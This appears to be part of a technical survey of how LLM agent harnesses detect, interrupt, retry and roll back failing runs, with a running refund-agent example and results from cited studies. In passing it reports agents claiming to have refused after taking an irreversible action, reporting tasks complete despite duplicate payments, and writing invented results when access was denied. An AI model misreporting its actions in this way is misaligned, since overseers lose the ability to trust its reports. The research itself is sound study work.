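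Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the critic's accuracy matters less than the agent's reaction, but their results only partly support this. In the HotPotQA pass from the first example, 78 of the 100 tasks received at least three interruptions, although only 42 would have failed without any. So the critic interrupted many runs that would have succeeded, despite its high AUROC on individual steps. Interrupting equally often at random steps produced almost the same success rate (49% against 51%). The researchers also estimated that a perfect critic, which interrupted only failing runs, would have raised success on HotPotQA by 4 to 8 points. MiniMax-M2.1 would have gained 4 points instead of losing 26. Better targeting would have prevented the harm, though the possible gain was small. Always choosing the better of two complete attempts would have gained 7 to 11 points.

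Some of the published counts also conflict with the success rates. The paper lists 58 recovered runs and 13 disrupted ones for GLM-4.7 on HotPotQA and GAIA combined, which would mean a clear gain, but the agent did not improve on either benchmark.

The experiment covers only simple interruptions, which did not tell the agent what was wrong. When the agent's own model wrote a more specific warning, Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 50% to 54%, still lower than without interruptions. MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 37% to 25%. The critic was also small, but versions with 14 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted failure no better.

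### Running a pilot

Vasudev and colleagues' main practical advice is to run 50 to 100 tasks with and without interruptions, estimate p, r and d, and switch interruptions on only if p is comfortably above the threshold. Their pilot correctly predicted a gain on ALFWorld but overestimated its size. Qwen-3-8B failed 94% of the time in the full test. At that failure rate, the pilot's r and d implied a gain of about 8 points, but the four variants gained between 1.1 and 2.8 points.

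Fifty tasks are too few to estimate both r and d well when nearly all runs end the same way. With a success rate of 11%, 50 tasks produce five or six successes, and the estimate of d depends entirely on them. The refund shop would have too few failures to estimate r. If its agent fails in 5% of runs, a pilot of 50 would produce two or three failures, and the shop would need about 600 runs to collect 30. It could save effort by including cases known to be difficult, as long as it uses the failure rate from ordinary traffic for p.

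### Interruptions with more information

Fixed checks can bring d close to zero. In Dubey's test on 120 runs, a system that acted only on failed checks raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. It recovered 25 failing runs and disrupted no correct ones, because the checks flagged none of them.

More specific advice can also help. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses the type of problem from the agent's latest steps and gives it up to five lessons from earlier recoveries. The researchers copied the agent's state at 200 points where Sentry was about to offer such advice, and continued each run with and without it. The agent overcame the flagged problem in 67 cases without advice and in 121 with it. With advice, it overcame 66 of the 133 problems it had not overcome alone (r = 0.50), but failed to overcome 12 of the 67 that it had (d = 0.18). These rates put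 the threshold for interrupting at about 27%, far below the 67% of cases in which the agent did not recover alone.

Sentry's own language model judged these recoveries, but human annotators agreed with its judgments 82% of the time. With the advice, 74 runs also ended with better task scores, 25 with worse scores and 101 with the same scores. The benefit depended on giving advice at the right moments. When Ji and colleagues removed the check for whether the agent needed help, so that advice arrived at every scheduled point, the average score on an online shopping test fell from 0.468 to 0.136, below the 0.170 the agent scored without any help.

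A system can also estimate the value of an interruption directly. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, trained small models to predict the chance of success if the agent continues, q₀, and if the system intervenes now, q₁. They combine the two as

score = (1 − q₀)·q₁ − λ·q₀·(1 − q₁)

where λ sets how heavily to weigh possible harm. If λ is 1, the score is simply q₁ − q₀. The researchers used λ = 2, which makes the system more cautious. If an intervention would raise the chance of success from 60% to 70%, for example, the score is 0.28 − 0.36 = −0.08, so the system lets the agent continue.

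In experiments on ALFWorld, the harness sometimes showed the agent an out-of-date observation, and the intervention was to make the agent look at its surroundings again. Even this mild step sometimes did harm. In 106 tasks with correct observations, the extra look rescued two runs that would otherwise have failed and spoiled six that would have succeeded. With outdated observations, it rescued 17 and spoiled ten. In a separate test it rescued ten runs, but eight of them also succeeded when the harness hid the result of the look from the agent, so a rescue doesn't prove that the agent received useful information.

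On 300 new runs, the trained system raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%. It rescued 11 runs and disrupted two, and it never intervened when the observation was correct. A simpler system that looked only for faulty observations, and intervened about as often, raised the success rate by 2 percentage points. The difference between the two gains is within the margin of error, so Xiao and colleagues have not yet shown that predicting the benefit of an intervention works better than detecting the error.

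The largest test in ordinary use comes from Meta. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reviews coding agents at regular intervals as they work and inserts advice when it finds a problem. According to an LLM judge, the agents recovered in 91% of the runs that received advice once. But that figure has no comparison group, so it includes agents that would have recovered anyway. Over 15 days, Meta switched the monitor on for a random half of its traffic. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, and engineers had to step in 4.2% less often. The improvements are real but modest, and the test did not measure how many tasks the agents completed. Nanda and colleagues noticed that when advice arrived late, the agent had sometimes already recovered.

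### How often agents recover without help

Duan and colleagues identified 1,403 errors in the 1,259 traces of their ReInBench dataset. Two language models first labelled when each error began and whether the agent resolved it, and three researchers then checked every label. Without a monitor interrupting them, the agents resolved 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks.

| Tasks | Agent's model | Errors | Resolved without help |
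|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 588 | 45.6% |
| Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 343 | 65.9% |
| Desktop | Kimi K2.5 | 271 | 60.9% |
| Web | GPT-5 | 201 | 32.8% |

All the web traces come from one model and one agent design, so the lower rate may not be due to the tasks. The desktop comparison is stronger evidence. On tasks where all three models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5's resolution rate was still 20.6 percentage points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. If newer models continue this trend, builders will have more reason to wait before interrupting the agent.

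When agents recovered from an error, the median time from its start to its resolution was two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, but the slowest recoveries took 78 and 48 steps respectively. Agents usually noticed an error after about one step, but the time they needed to correct it varied much more.

These figures suggest how long to wait before interrupting. When a desktop error begins, the agent has a 55% chance of recovering from it. At least half of those recoveries happen within two steps, so if the error remains after two steps, the agent's chance of recovering later is at most about 38%. For web tasks, the chance of recovery falls from 33% to at most about 20% after three steps. This calculation assumes that the roughly 9% of desktop recoveries without a clear start or end were as fast as the others.

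Runs succeeded 60.0% of the time when the agent resolved every error, 20.6% when it resolved none, and 18.0% when it resolved only some, so a single remaining error may be enough to ruin the task. A monitor should therefore keep watching after a recovery. The comparison does not prove that recovery caused the success, because agents probably recover and succeed more often on easier tasks.

Agents that had already resolved an error resolved 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that an agent learns from its first correction, and interrupting it early could prevent that learning. The difference could also arise because some types of error are easier to resolve than others.

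### Predicting which errors will persist

Waiting would cost less if the system could tell at once which errors the agent will resolve. Duan and colleagues built ReCoF for this purpose. It receives the goal and up to five recent steps, ending with the error, and estimates the chance that the error will persist. It combines several small classifiers, trained on the text and screenshots of past errors, with the opinion of an LLM judge. Let xⱼ be classifier j's score, and let s be +1 if the judge expects the error to persist and −1 if it expects a recovery. The combined score is then

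z = b + u·s + Σⱼ (wⱼ + s·vⱼ)·xⱼ

A logistic function converts z to a probability. The constant b depends on the agent's model, and training sets all the weights. The terms vⱼ let the judge's output change how much each classifier counts. For example, a classifier might be reliable when the judge predicts a recovery but misleading when it doesn't.

The researchers tested ReCoF on 238 errors from desktop tasks not seen in training. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall, and gives equal weight to errors that persist and errors that the agent resolves.

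| Agent's model | Persisting errors identified | Correct among errors predicted to persist | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 of the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75% | 70% | 73.5 | 68.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 72% | 74.2 | 72.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 59% | 71% | 73.0 | 61.7 |

In each case, the best alternative to ReCoF was to ask a language model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, ReCoF's advantage over that alternative is smaller than the variation between ReCoF's own training runs. ReCoF would also not interrupt the agent for a quarter to two-fifths of the persisting errors. These results assume the system already knows which step contains the error, but a live monitor would first have to find it.

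Duan and colleagues tested only the predictions, not the interventions, so their results can't show whether using ReCoF would help agents complete more tasks. Even when an agent wouldn't recover from an error on its own, interrupting it may not help.

### Waiting on reversible errors, stopping before irreversible actions

The self-recovery times and the disruption rule suggest a policy that none of the researchers tested as a whole. If an error has had no lasting effect, the system waits two or three steps and interrupts only if the error remains. Before any action that is hard to undo, the system pauses the run and resolves every open flag. A builder would need to test this policy on their own agent.

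The reason to treat irreversible actions differently is that the rule counts every failure equally, while their costs can differ widely. If saving a failing run is worth G and spoiling a successful one costs L, interruption pays when

p > d·L / (r·G + d·L)

If a wrong refund costs the shop $80 and a needless interruption costs $8 in staff time, the threshold falls from 82% to 32% with the ALFWorld values of r and d. Pausing to check also disrupts the agent less than sending it a warning, because if the check passes, the harness adds nothing to the model's input and a sound run loses only a little time.

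A system that waits for visible signs of failure will often intervene too late. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents. In half of the runs, the decisive error had occurred by step 7. Runs typically became impossible to save around step 12, but the first visible sign of failure appeared only around step 16. A system can therefore wait about five steps after the error and still act in time, but only if a monitor has detected the error. The monitors in that analysis caught fewer than 9% of failures in time.

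Zhao and colleagues use a small model to review each action before the harness carries it out. The model lets the action proceed, sends the agent back with advice, or pauses the run to ask a person. They trained it to intervene only when this was likely to help the agent finish, rather than correct every imperfect action. It increased the share of completed coding tasks by up to 14% on a 50-task benchmark.

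To apply the policy, the builder must decide in advance which actions count as irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's context, which the harness can always restore by deleting later entries, from the outside world, which it can restore only partly. The harness should enforce the pause itself, because agents don't reliably report whether they held back. In tests for *AgentAbstain* (2026), agents sometimes took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

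For the refund agent, the policy would work as follows.

| Problem | Steps left before an irreversible action | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The policy search at step 5 returns nothing | Payment is three steps away | Let the agent reword the search two or three times, then interrupt |
| The agent adopts the 60-day limit at step 6 | One more step, then payment | Allow step 7, then hold the payment and check the limit |
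| The payment at step 8 times out | A second payment could come next | Block any new payment until the system knows whether the first went through |
| The note at step 10 contains a mistake | The email comes next | Hold the email if it repeats the mistake; otherwise let the agent correct the note |

In the second case, waiting gives the agent little chance to recover, because it has only one step before the payment and the median recovery in desktop tasks took two. The monitor may also have missed the error, so the harness should run the fixed check on the returns limit before every payment, whether or not a flag is open. If the harness blocks the payment and tells the agent why, the agent can still decline the refund correctly.

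## Retrying a failed step

A retry helps only if something differs the second time. An overloaded payment service may accept the same request ten seconds later, but a call without an order number will fail until the agent adds one. A refund that the agent has no permission to issue will fail every time. A refund may also have gone through without the harness receiving confirmation, in which case a retry pays the customer twice.

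### Four kinds of error

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts tool errors into four kinds, based on what the agent should do next. The table applies these kinds to the refund agent.

| Kind | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | The order database is briefly overloaded | Wait and repeat the same call |
| Fixable | The call leaves out the order number | Repeat the call with the correction |
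| Unrecoverable | The agent has no permission to issue refunds | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | The database finds no such order | Investigate before deciding |

A "No such order" error could mean a typing error, the wrong customer account or a deleted record, and each needs a different next step. The kind of error also depends on which action failed. A timeout during the policy search is transient, since searching twice does no harm, but a timeout during the payment is ambiguous because the money may already have moved.

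AWS advises builders to classify a failure before responding to it. It lists retrying every failure the same way as a common mistake, because retrying a call that can't succeed delays the person who could fix the problem. But software often can't tell from an error message what kind of failure occurred. Woo and colleagues wrote rules that look for phrases such as "rate limit" (transient) or "permission denied" (unrecoverable) and give no advice when the case is uncertain. On a benchmark whose error messages they had not seen, the rules gave the right advice for 30% of errors, the wrong advice for 4% and no advice for the other 66%. Tool builders can avoid this guesswork by making the tool return the kind of error along with the message.

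Misreading the refund policy fits none of the four kinds at first, because no tool returns an error. The mistake becomes fixable once the harness blocks the payment and gives the reason.

### Waiting and repeating

For transient errors, the usual method is *exponential backoff* with *jitter*. The harness waits for a random time before each retry, and the upper limit on that time doubles with every attempt:

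wait = random(0, min(cap, base · 2^attempt))

Here attempt is 0 before the first retry, base is the starting limit, and cap is the longest wait the builder allows. With a base of 1 second and a cap of 30 seconds, the limits are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds for the first five retries, then 30 seconds for every later retry. The average wait is half the limit.

Doubling the wait after each failed attempt gives an overloaded service time to recover. Adding a random amount to each wait, called jitter, keeps many callers from retrying at the same time. If an outage interrupts 1,000 agents at the same moment and each waits exactly one second, the service receives 1,000 requests at once and may fail again.

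Backoff also needs a limit on the number of attempts, and AWS recommends a *retry budget* that caps retries across the whole system. If a service fails for everyone and each caller makes three attempts, the failing service gets three times its usual traffic. A budget that allows one retry for every ten ordinary calls would limit the increase to 10%. AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* adds that each tool should have its own timeout and retry policy, and that the harness should stop calling a tool that keeps failing.

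Retries multiply when several layers of software each make their own. Suppose the network library, the tool's code, the harness and the agent all make up to three attempts. One failing request can then produce 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 calls. If each call times out after 10 seconds, the agent spends 13.5 minutes on timeouts alone. A simpler design lets one layer retry and has the others pass the error on.

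### When the first attempt may have worked

Automatic retries are dangerous for payments, emails and other actions with lasting effects. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) gave agents office tasks with six simulated services, injected faults such as lost confirmations, and checked each service's records for duplicates. Without automatic retries, four models did everything exactly once in 72% of the runs with faults. When the client software resent failed requests with exponential backoff, as many libraries do by default, the figure fell to 50%. The software had sent the duplicate before any sign of a problem reached the model.

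Some actions, such as marking an order as refunded, are naturally *idempotent*, meaning that repeating them has the same effect as doing them once. Sending $80 isn't naturally idempotent, but an *idempotency key* can make it so. The key is a label that the caller attaches to a request, and the service carries out at most one request with each key. If the headphones are part of a $200 order, a second $80 refund would still be within the order total.

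| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The harness requests an $80 refund with the key `order-4417-headphones` |
| 2 s | The service moves the money and stores the result under that key |
| 3 s | The network loses the confirmation |
| 10 s | The harness stops waiting |
| 11 s | The harness sends the same request with the same key |
| 12 s | The service finds the key, moves no money and returns the stored result |

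The harness should create one key for each intended refund and reuse it for every attempt. If the customer returns two identical pairs of headphones, each refund needs its own key. In Li's tests with requests that arrived late, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both caused duplicates. When the first attempt had no key, 68% of the 56 retries caused duplicates.

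An agent without keys can look up whether the refund exists and resend the request only if it doesn't. The six most capable models in Li's tests usually did this after a timeout. When the action had gone through and only the confirmation was missing, they caused a duplicate in 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still on its way, they caused one in 56% of runs, because the look-up found nothing and the agent sent a second request.

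Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem. To always complete the task when the first request is lost, an agent must eventually resend it. If the first request is only delayed until after that, the agent sees the same evidence and resends it, causing a duplicate. Waiting before the look-up works only if the builder knows the longest possible delay. When every late request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave 99% exactly-once success. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait gave 84%. Keys attached by the harness gave 94% and cut the average run from 50 simulated minutes to 1.5.

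The next table shows how often four models caused duplicates when few services accepted keys and when all services did. In both cases, the agents decided for themselves whether to use a key.

| What happened to the request | Few services accept keys | All services accept keys |
|---|---|---|
| Took effect, but the agent saw a timeout | 9% | 4% |
| Took effect, but the agent saw a server error | 21% | 6% |
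| Was still on its way after a timeout | 61% | 9% |
| Took effect for only half of a batch | 25% | 0% |
| Arrived twice because of the network | 74% | 7% |

Across all faults, offering keys everywhere cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The services were simulated, so the rates depend on the faults Li chose, but the advantage of keys follows from how they work. Duplicates are also easy to miss. In the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of runs that contained a duplicate.

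### Repeating a model's step

Sending a network request again repeats exactly the same message, and the cause of the failure, such as an overloaded server, often goes away by itself. Asking a model to repeat a step is different. The cause may be the model's reading of the policy, which is still there on the next attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

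1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

but only if the attempts are independent. Suppose an agent gets half of a shop's difficult refund requests right. In one version of this example, every attempt at every request has a 50% chance. In the other, the agent always misreads the policy for 40% of the requests and succeeds five times in six on the rest, which also averages 50%.

| Attempts | Independent attempts | Same 40% always misread |
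|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 3 | 88% | 60% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 60% |

A builder can't tell these cases apart using a single average, and has to run the agent several times on the same requests and count the requests it never gets right. Even then, the formula only shows that a correct attempt exists, and the system still has to identify it.

At the extreme, a model can be set to always choose the most likely next token. The same input then gives the same output on the software Woo and colleagues used, and all 630 synthetic conversations they reran matched token for token. Under these settings, retrying a step unchanged can help only if a tool returns something new.

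With ordinary random sampling, a model that rewrites a tool call may change the amount or the idempotency key, as two of Li's agents did. After a network error, the harness should resend the stored call instead of having the model write it again. The failed attempt also stays in the model's input, where past mistakes can make new ones more likely.

### How the error reaches the agent

Woo and colleagues tested whether the way a harness reports an error changes what the agent does next. Normally the model sees the error as the result of its tool call. The harness can add a sentence of guidance, for example that the failure is temporary and the same call should work. It can also restate the error in a note where the user's messages appear, and either keep or delete the failed call.

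Their first study ran 720 conversations with each of six small open models, combining 60 scenarios, three kinds of error and four ways of reporting the error. When the harness left a transient error in the tool result without adding guidance, five of the six repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one never did. When the harness deleted the failed call and put the error in a note, the same five nearly always responded correctly to transient and fixable errors.

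The sixth model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed a drawback of this method. After errors it could not fix, it kept calling tools instead of stopping. Explicitly telling it not to call any tool again had no effect in 60 cases. When the harness kept the failed call and added a new user message after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60.

A second study tested this alternative on 13 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors with the ordinary tool result, 2% when the harness deleted the failed call, and 100% when the harness kept the call and added a new message. Averaged over all models, the new message beat deletion by 4 to 5 percentage points, but the two methods were practically equal when the two Llama models were excluded. At 30 moments taken from real coding sessions, the new message raised the share of correct next actions by about 34 percentage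 points compared with the ordinary tool result, to between 56% and 58%.

The harness in those studies was given the location and type of each error. In a third study, the software had to infer them using the wording rules described earlier. This software raised the success rate on tasks with explicit errors in the ToolMaze benchmark by 14 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 11 points for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on another benchmark, Loud/Quiet. A version given the exact type of fault scored another 17 to 19 points higher on ToolMaze, even though it left its advice in the tool result, the weaker position in the earlier studies. Better information about the error can apparently matter more than where the advice is placed.

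The added message had the clearest effect when a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that denied it access. With the message, the agent made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent reported the problem in seven of 12 runs and wrote a file of invented results in five. These runs used only two models and six tasks, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Woo and colleagues also review other experiments that compare ways to retry. Ray and Goyal found that feedback listing the allowed alternatives raised the number of tasks one model repaired from 14 to 36 out of 50. In an experiment on database queries by Prokopiou and colleagues, however, the raw error message worked about as well as more detailed feedback. Gumaan studied very small models and found that a record of the failed call raised the chance of repeating it from 6% to 54%. A description of the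 failure removed about three quarters of this effect. Deleting the failed attempt and starting with a fresh context led to the most repeats, probably because nothing showed the model that the call had failed. A harness that restarts a step this way should therefore include a short note on what went wrong.

Woo and colleagues tested open models well below the current frontier, and stronger models may need less help. They also did not measure side effects. A message that encourages a retry is unsafe for a payment without an idempotency key. Placing an error in a user message can also give the error more authority, which an attacker who controls the tool's output could exploit.

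### Retrying with lessons from earlier failures

Sentry, the system by Ji and colleagues that gives agents advice from past recoveries, uses two kinds of retry. If an action has an invalid format, Sentry shows the agent the required format and asks for only a corrected action. The environment accepted the correction in 93% of cases. For loops and poorly supported reasoning, Sentry looks up lessons from similar failures. By Sentry's own assessment, agents recovered from 64% of loops and 70% of cases of poorly supported reasoning, though these figures include agents that would have recovered anyway.

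In a separate test of how much the lessons contribute, Ji and colleagues collected lessons from 50 tasks and applied them to 50 others, using the small model Qwen3.5-9B. The benchmarks included WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Mind2Web Replay, which measures how much of a recorded web task the agent completes.

| Help given to the agent | WebShop score | Mind2Web Replay score |
|---|---|---|
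| None | 0.186 | 0.421 |
| Detection and retries without lessons | 0.251 | 0.533 |
| Lessons shown after a matching failure | 0.364 | 0.651 |
| The same, with all lessons also in view throughout | 0.296 | 0.599 |
| Lessons shown after a failure, with new ones added during the test | 0.495 | 0.729 |

Retrieved lessons worked clearly better than generic repair instructions, but keeping all the lessons in the agent's input made the results worse. Advice such as "broaden the search" helps an agent that is stuck but can distract one that has already found the right product. In the main comparison, Sentry used 1.54 times as many tokens as the unaided agent.

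Wink, Meta's monitor for coding agents, writes new advice for each problem instead of retrieving lessons. In Ji and colleagues' tests, it raised the WebShop score from 0.170 to 0.264 but lowered the share of software problems solved from 20% to 18%. At Meta, Nanda and colleagues compared sessions in which the monitor gave advice with sessions in which it only recorded problems. The monitor found misbehaviour in 15.1% of its checks with advice and 18.6% without. Runs recovered 91% of the time after a single piece of advice, but 79% of the time when they needed advice more than once. The researchers reviewed a sample of runs that did not recover and found that the most common reason, in 37% of cases, was that the agent had ignored the advice.

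### What agents do without instructions

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) recorded how agents respond to problems when they have no recovery system. The study gave nine models 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. A language model then read 4,032 traces and marked which of 14 recovery strategies, including "other", appeared in each.

The table shows how often agents used 12 of the strategies in the 3,625 runs that used at least one strategy. "Other" appeared in 0.3% of runs, and the paper gives no rate for handling pop-ups and login screens. The last column compares runs with and without each strategy, separately for each model, and shows the lowest and highest difference in score out of 100.

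| Strategy | Runs using it | Difference in score across models |
|---|---|---|
| Break the task into smaller steps | 86.8% | −8 to +32 |
| Look up the correct value | 79.8% | +1 to +28 |
| Retry with changed arguments | 49.8% | −17 to +3 |
| Read the error message for clues | 46.3% | −14 to +4 |
| Check the preconditions first | 46.3% | 0 to +13 |
| Change the whole approach | 40.8% | −14 to 0 |
| Return to an earlier step for information | 20.0% | −17 to +1 |
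| Retry unchanged | 12.1% | −36 to +1 |
| Skip the problem and continue | 11.1% | −17 to 0 |
| Switch to another tool | 7.6% | −18 to +1 |
| Use a backup method | 7.4% | −26 to 0 |
| Wait and retry | 0.3% | Too rare to measure |

Retrying a failed step unchanged had the worst association with success for most models. Llama 4 Scout, the lowest-scoring model, did this in 41% of its runs, compared with 3% for DeepSeek-V3.2, the highest-scoring one. Looking up the correct value was positively associated with success for all nine models, though the association was close to zero for Grok 4.1 Fast.

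These differences don't prove that one strategy works better than another. Agents retry and switch tools mostly when a task is going badly, so difficult tasks lower the scores of those strategies. Breaking a task into steps may also be part of ordinary work rather than a response to an error. Waiting was probably rare because the services were local copies that seldom had temporary faults, so the low score for unchanged retries is weak evidence of how well they work after network errors.

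When Pysklo and colleagues gave agents the relevant tool documentation, the agents recovered from errors in the arguments they passed to tools about 21 percentage points more often. No run succeeded after the agent had chosen the wrong operation, even with the documentation.

### Several attempts and a choice

A system can also make several attempts from the start and choose one result. If three independent attempts each succeed with probability 0.6, at least one succeeds 94% of the time, and a perfect check would find it. A majority vote would be right only 65% of the time if the wrong attempts all agree. Most of the possible gain therefore depends on the check. As with restarting a failed run, the attempts must leave no lasting effects.

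Voting works better on small steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Their system, MAKER, correctly made all 1,048,575 moves needed to solve the puzzle with 20 disks.

MAKER gives each move to a separate model call, which receives only the information needed for that move. It samples answers until one has k more votes than any other. If the correct answer has probability p and all wrong samples give the same answer, the correct one wins with probability

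pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The next table applies this formula to the 20-disk puzzle, assuming that a single call is right 99% of the time.

| Lead required, k | Errors per move | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

A lead of four needs at least four calls per move, or more than four million for the puzzle. Small models without extended reasoning were good enough, which keeps each call cheap. MAKER discards badly formatted replies and samples again instead of repairing them, because a formatting mistake may indicate faulty reasoning. Discarding a reply and sampling again is easy when a step is one short call and has had no outside effects.

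The result depends on features that few business tasks share. Meyerson and colleagues assume someone has already divided the task into steps, and tested execution rather than planning. Each answer was short and exact, so the program could count votes by looking for identical moves. Two different replies to an angry customer may both be good, and comparing them would require another model. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code can also solve the Towers of Hanoi, which they chose to test reliability over a very long run.

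Voting also requires the correct answer to be more likely than any wrong one. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes MAKER's votes as "stochastic redundancy", meaning repeated random samples rather than a fixed logical check. Voting can correct an occasional mistake but not a consistent misunderstanding. If the refund agent reads the limit correctly 40% of the time and otherwise always answers 60 days, a vote that requires a lead of three picks the correct limit 23% of the time.

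## Undoing the effects of a failed step

A retry often needs a clean starting point. If the refund agent misreads the policy at step 6 and a check blocks the payment at step 8, the mistaken 60-day limit is still in the conversation, and the agent may rely on it again. If the shop finds the mistake only after step 12, the agent has also sent the money and the email. A full recovery must handle three kinds of state.

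| State | In the refund run | How to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Messages, tool results and the mistaken 60-day limit | Delete everything after a chosen step |
| The agent's own files | A draft of the email | Restore a saved copy |
| External systems | The payment, the order record and the sent email | Ask each system to reverse the change, if it can |

### Saving checkpoints and resuming a run

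Software for *durable execution* saves a checkpoint after every step or stage, so that a crash doesn't force the run to start over.

1. Before each tool call, the harness writes the call and its arguments to a log on disk and marks it as pending.
2. The harness runs the tool.
3. It writes the result to the log and marks the call as completed.
4. After a crash, a new process reads the log from the beginning. For each completed call, it gives the model the recorded result instead of running the tool again.
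5. At the end of the log, the run continues normally.

If the refund agent's server crashes after step 9, the new process reads the first nine steps from the log and continues with the account note, so it doesn't send a second payment. AWS recommends its Step Functions software, which saves the state at every transition between stages and can restart a workflow from the stage that failed. Work inside an unfinished stage may run again, so the payment should be in its own stage.

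The difficult case is a crash during step 8, when the log lists the payment as pending. The harness should resend the stored request with its original idempotency key, as it would after a timeout. Having the model rewrite the request is especially risky after a crash. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that agents produce different tool calls after a restore, which can defeat duplicate detection.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats a run as a *transaction*, a group of changes that should either all take effect or all be cancelled. The paper sets out what to do after a crash at each point in the run.

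| State of the transaction at the crash | Cordon's response |
|---|---|
| Prepared, with no record of execution | Cancel it |
| Partly executed | Ask a person to review it, since the log can't show how far the commands got |
| Under validation | Validate it again |
| Approved, but not yet final | Finish if the saved files still match the record; otherwise roll back |
| External action already sent | Don't resend it without evidence that the first attempt failed |

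### Rolling back the conversation

Rollback can also help when nothing has crashed. Dubey tested it on 55 runs that had produced wrong answers. The system returned each run to its last fact-gathering step, rebuilt the conversation up to that point, and let the model continue. Dubey repeated the experiment three times with different messages to the model.

| What the model received after the rollback | Runs recovered |
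|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The check's finding, including the values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

The first row shows how often a fresh attempt succeeds by luck. The message naming the failed check recovered nearly three times as many runs, using about one extra model call per run. This accounts for the rise in success from 52% to 73% mentioned earlier. It was the only message whose advantage over a plain rerun held up after Dubey corrected for testing several alternatives. The gap between 45% and 36% is less certain.

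Messages that included the values recovered no more runs than messages that only named the failed check, even though the values included the correct total in 26 of the 55 runs. The gain therefore didn't come from giving the model the answer. Perhaps the model uses the check's name to find the right part of the work but still has to redo the calculation, though Dubey did not test this explanation. For the refund agent, a builder could start with "the returns-limit check failed" and add the 30-day figure only if that doesn't work.

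These runs needed only a new calculation or another look at the facts, so restoring the conversation was enough. In a separate test with five types of injected failure, a rerun fixed only cases where the agent had drifted from its goal (four out of five). When a tool was broken, the rerun fetched the same bad result, because restoring the conversation could not repair the tool.

Some runs may also not need the conversation rolled back. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a run in which rollback helped mainly by clearing four dead-end attempts from the model's input. The paper acknowledges that the agent could plausibly have succeeded without a rollback by changing its strategy.

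### Rerunning a task after it has failed

Some failures are found only at the end of a run, when the system has to repeat the whole task. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of rerun on the retail, airline and banking tasks in τ-bench. The system maps how the steps of the failed run depend on each other and looks for unusual steps. A language model then writes an explanation of the likely cause and short guidance for the next attempt. The system also records which problems earlier attempts have fixed, and it can repeat the guidance to the agent during the rerun. Each task gets up to three reruns.

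| Help given to the agent (Qwen3.7-max) | Banking tasks repaired, of 83 | All tasks repaired, of 123 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 (27%) | 53 (43%) |
| The evaluator's verdict on the last run | 17 (20%) | 48 (39%) |
| The agent's own reflections | 22 (27%) | 55 (45%) |
| Guidance at the start of the rerun | 39 (47%) | 74 (60%) |
| Guidance and reminders | 49 (59%) | 85 (69%) |

The reminders matter because agents stop following the guidance over time. When agents received it only at the start, 99% of reruns complied at first, 71% at step 5, and fewer than half by step 13. In banking, adding reminders repaired 13 tasks that guidance alone had not, but three tasks that guidance alone had repaired failed. Those three runs received an average of 29 reminders, compared with 11 in the runs that benefited. Zhao and colleagues suggest that repeated warnings about a necessary action can make an agent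 replan instead of carrying it out.

These results can't be ranked against Dubey's because the agents, tasks and failures were different. Dubey's system also acted before delivering an answer, whereas AgentTether starts after a run has failed. The AgentTether experiment included only tasks that had failed at first, so it didn't measure what would happen if the system wrongly reran a successful one. The banking tasks were simulated. A real bank would have to deal with any transfers or account closures from the first attempt before making a second.

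### Restoring files as well

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that only 27 of 435 works covered rollback and that recovery was almost never measured. One system with detailed measurements is AgentRewind. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, save a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision:

dₜ = (cₜ, sₜ)

Here cₜ is the conversation and sₜ is the state of the agent's working folder. When the agent decides it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a short note on what it has learned. The system restores the conversation and the files together, then adds the note to the conversation. The researchers tested GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks, removing one part of the system at a time.

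| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
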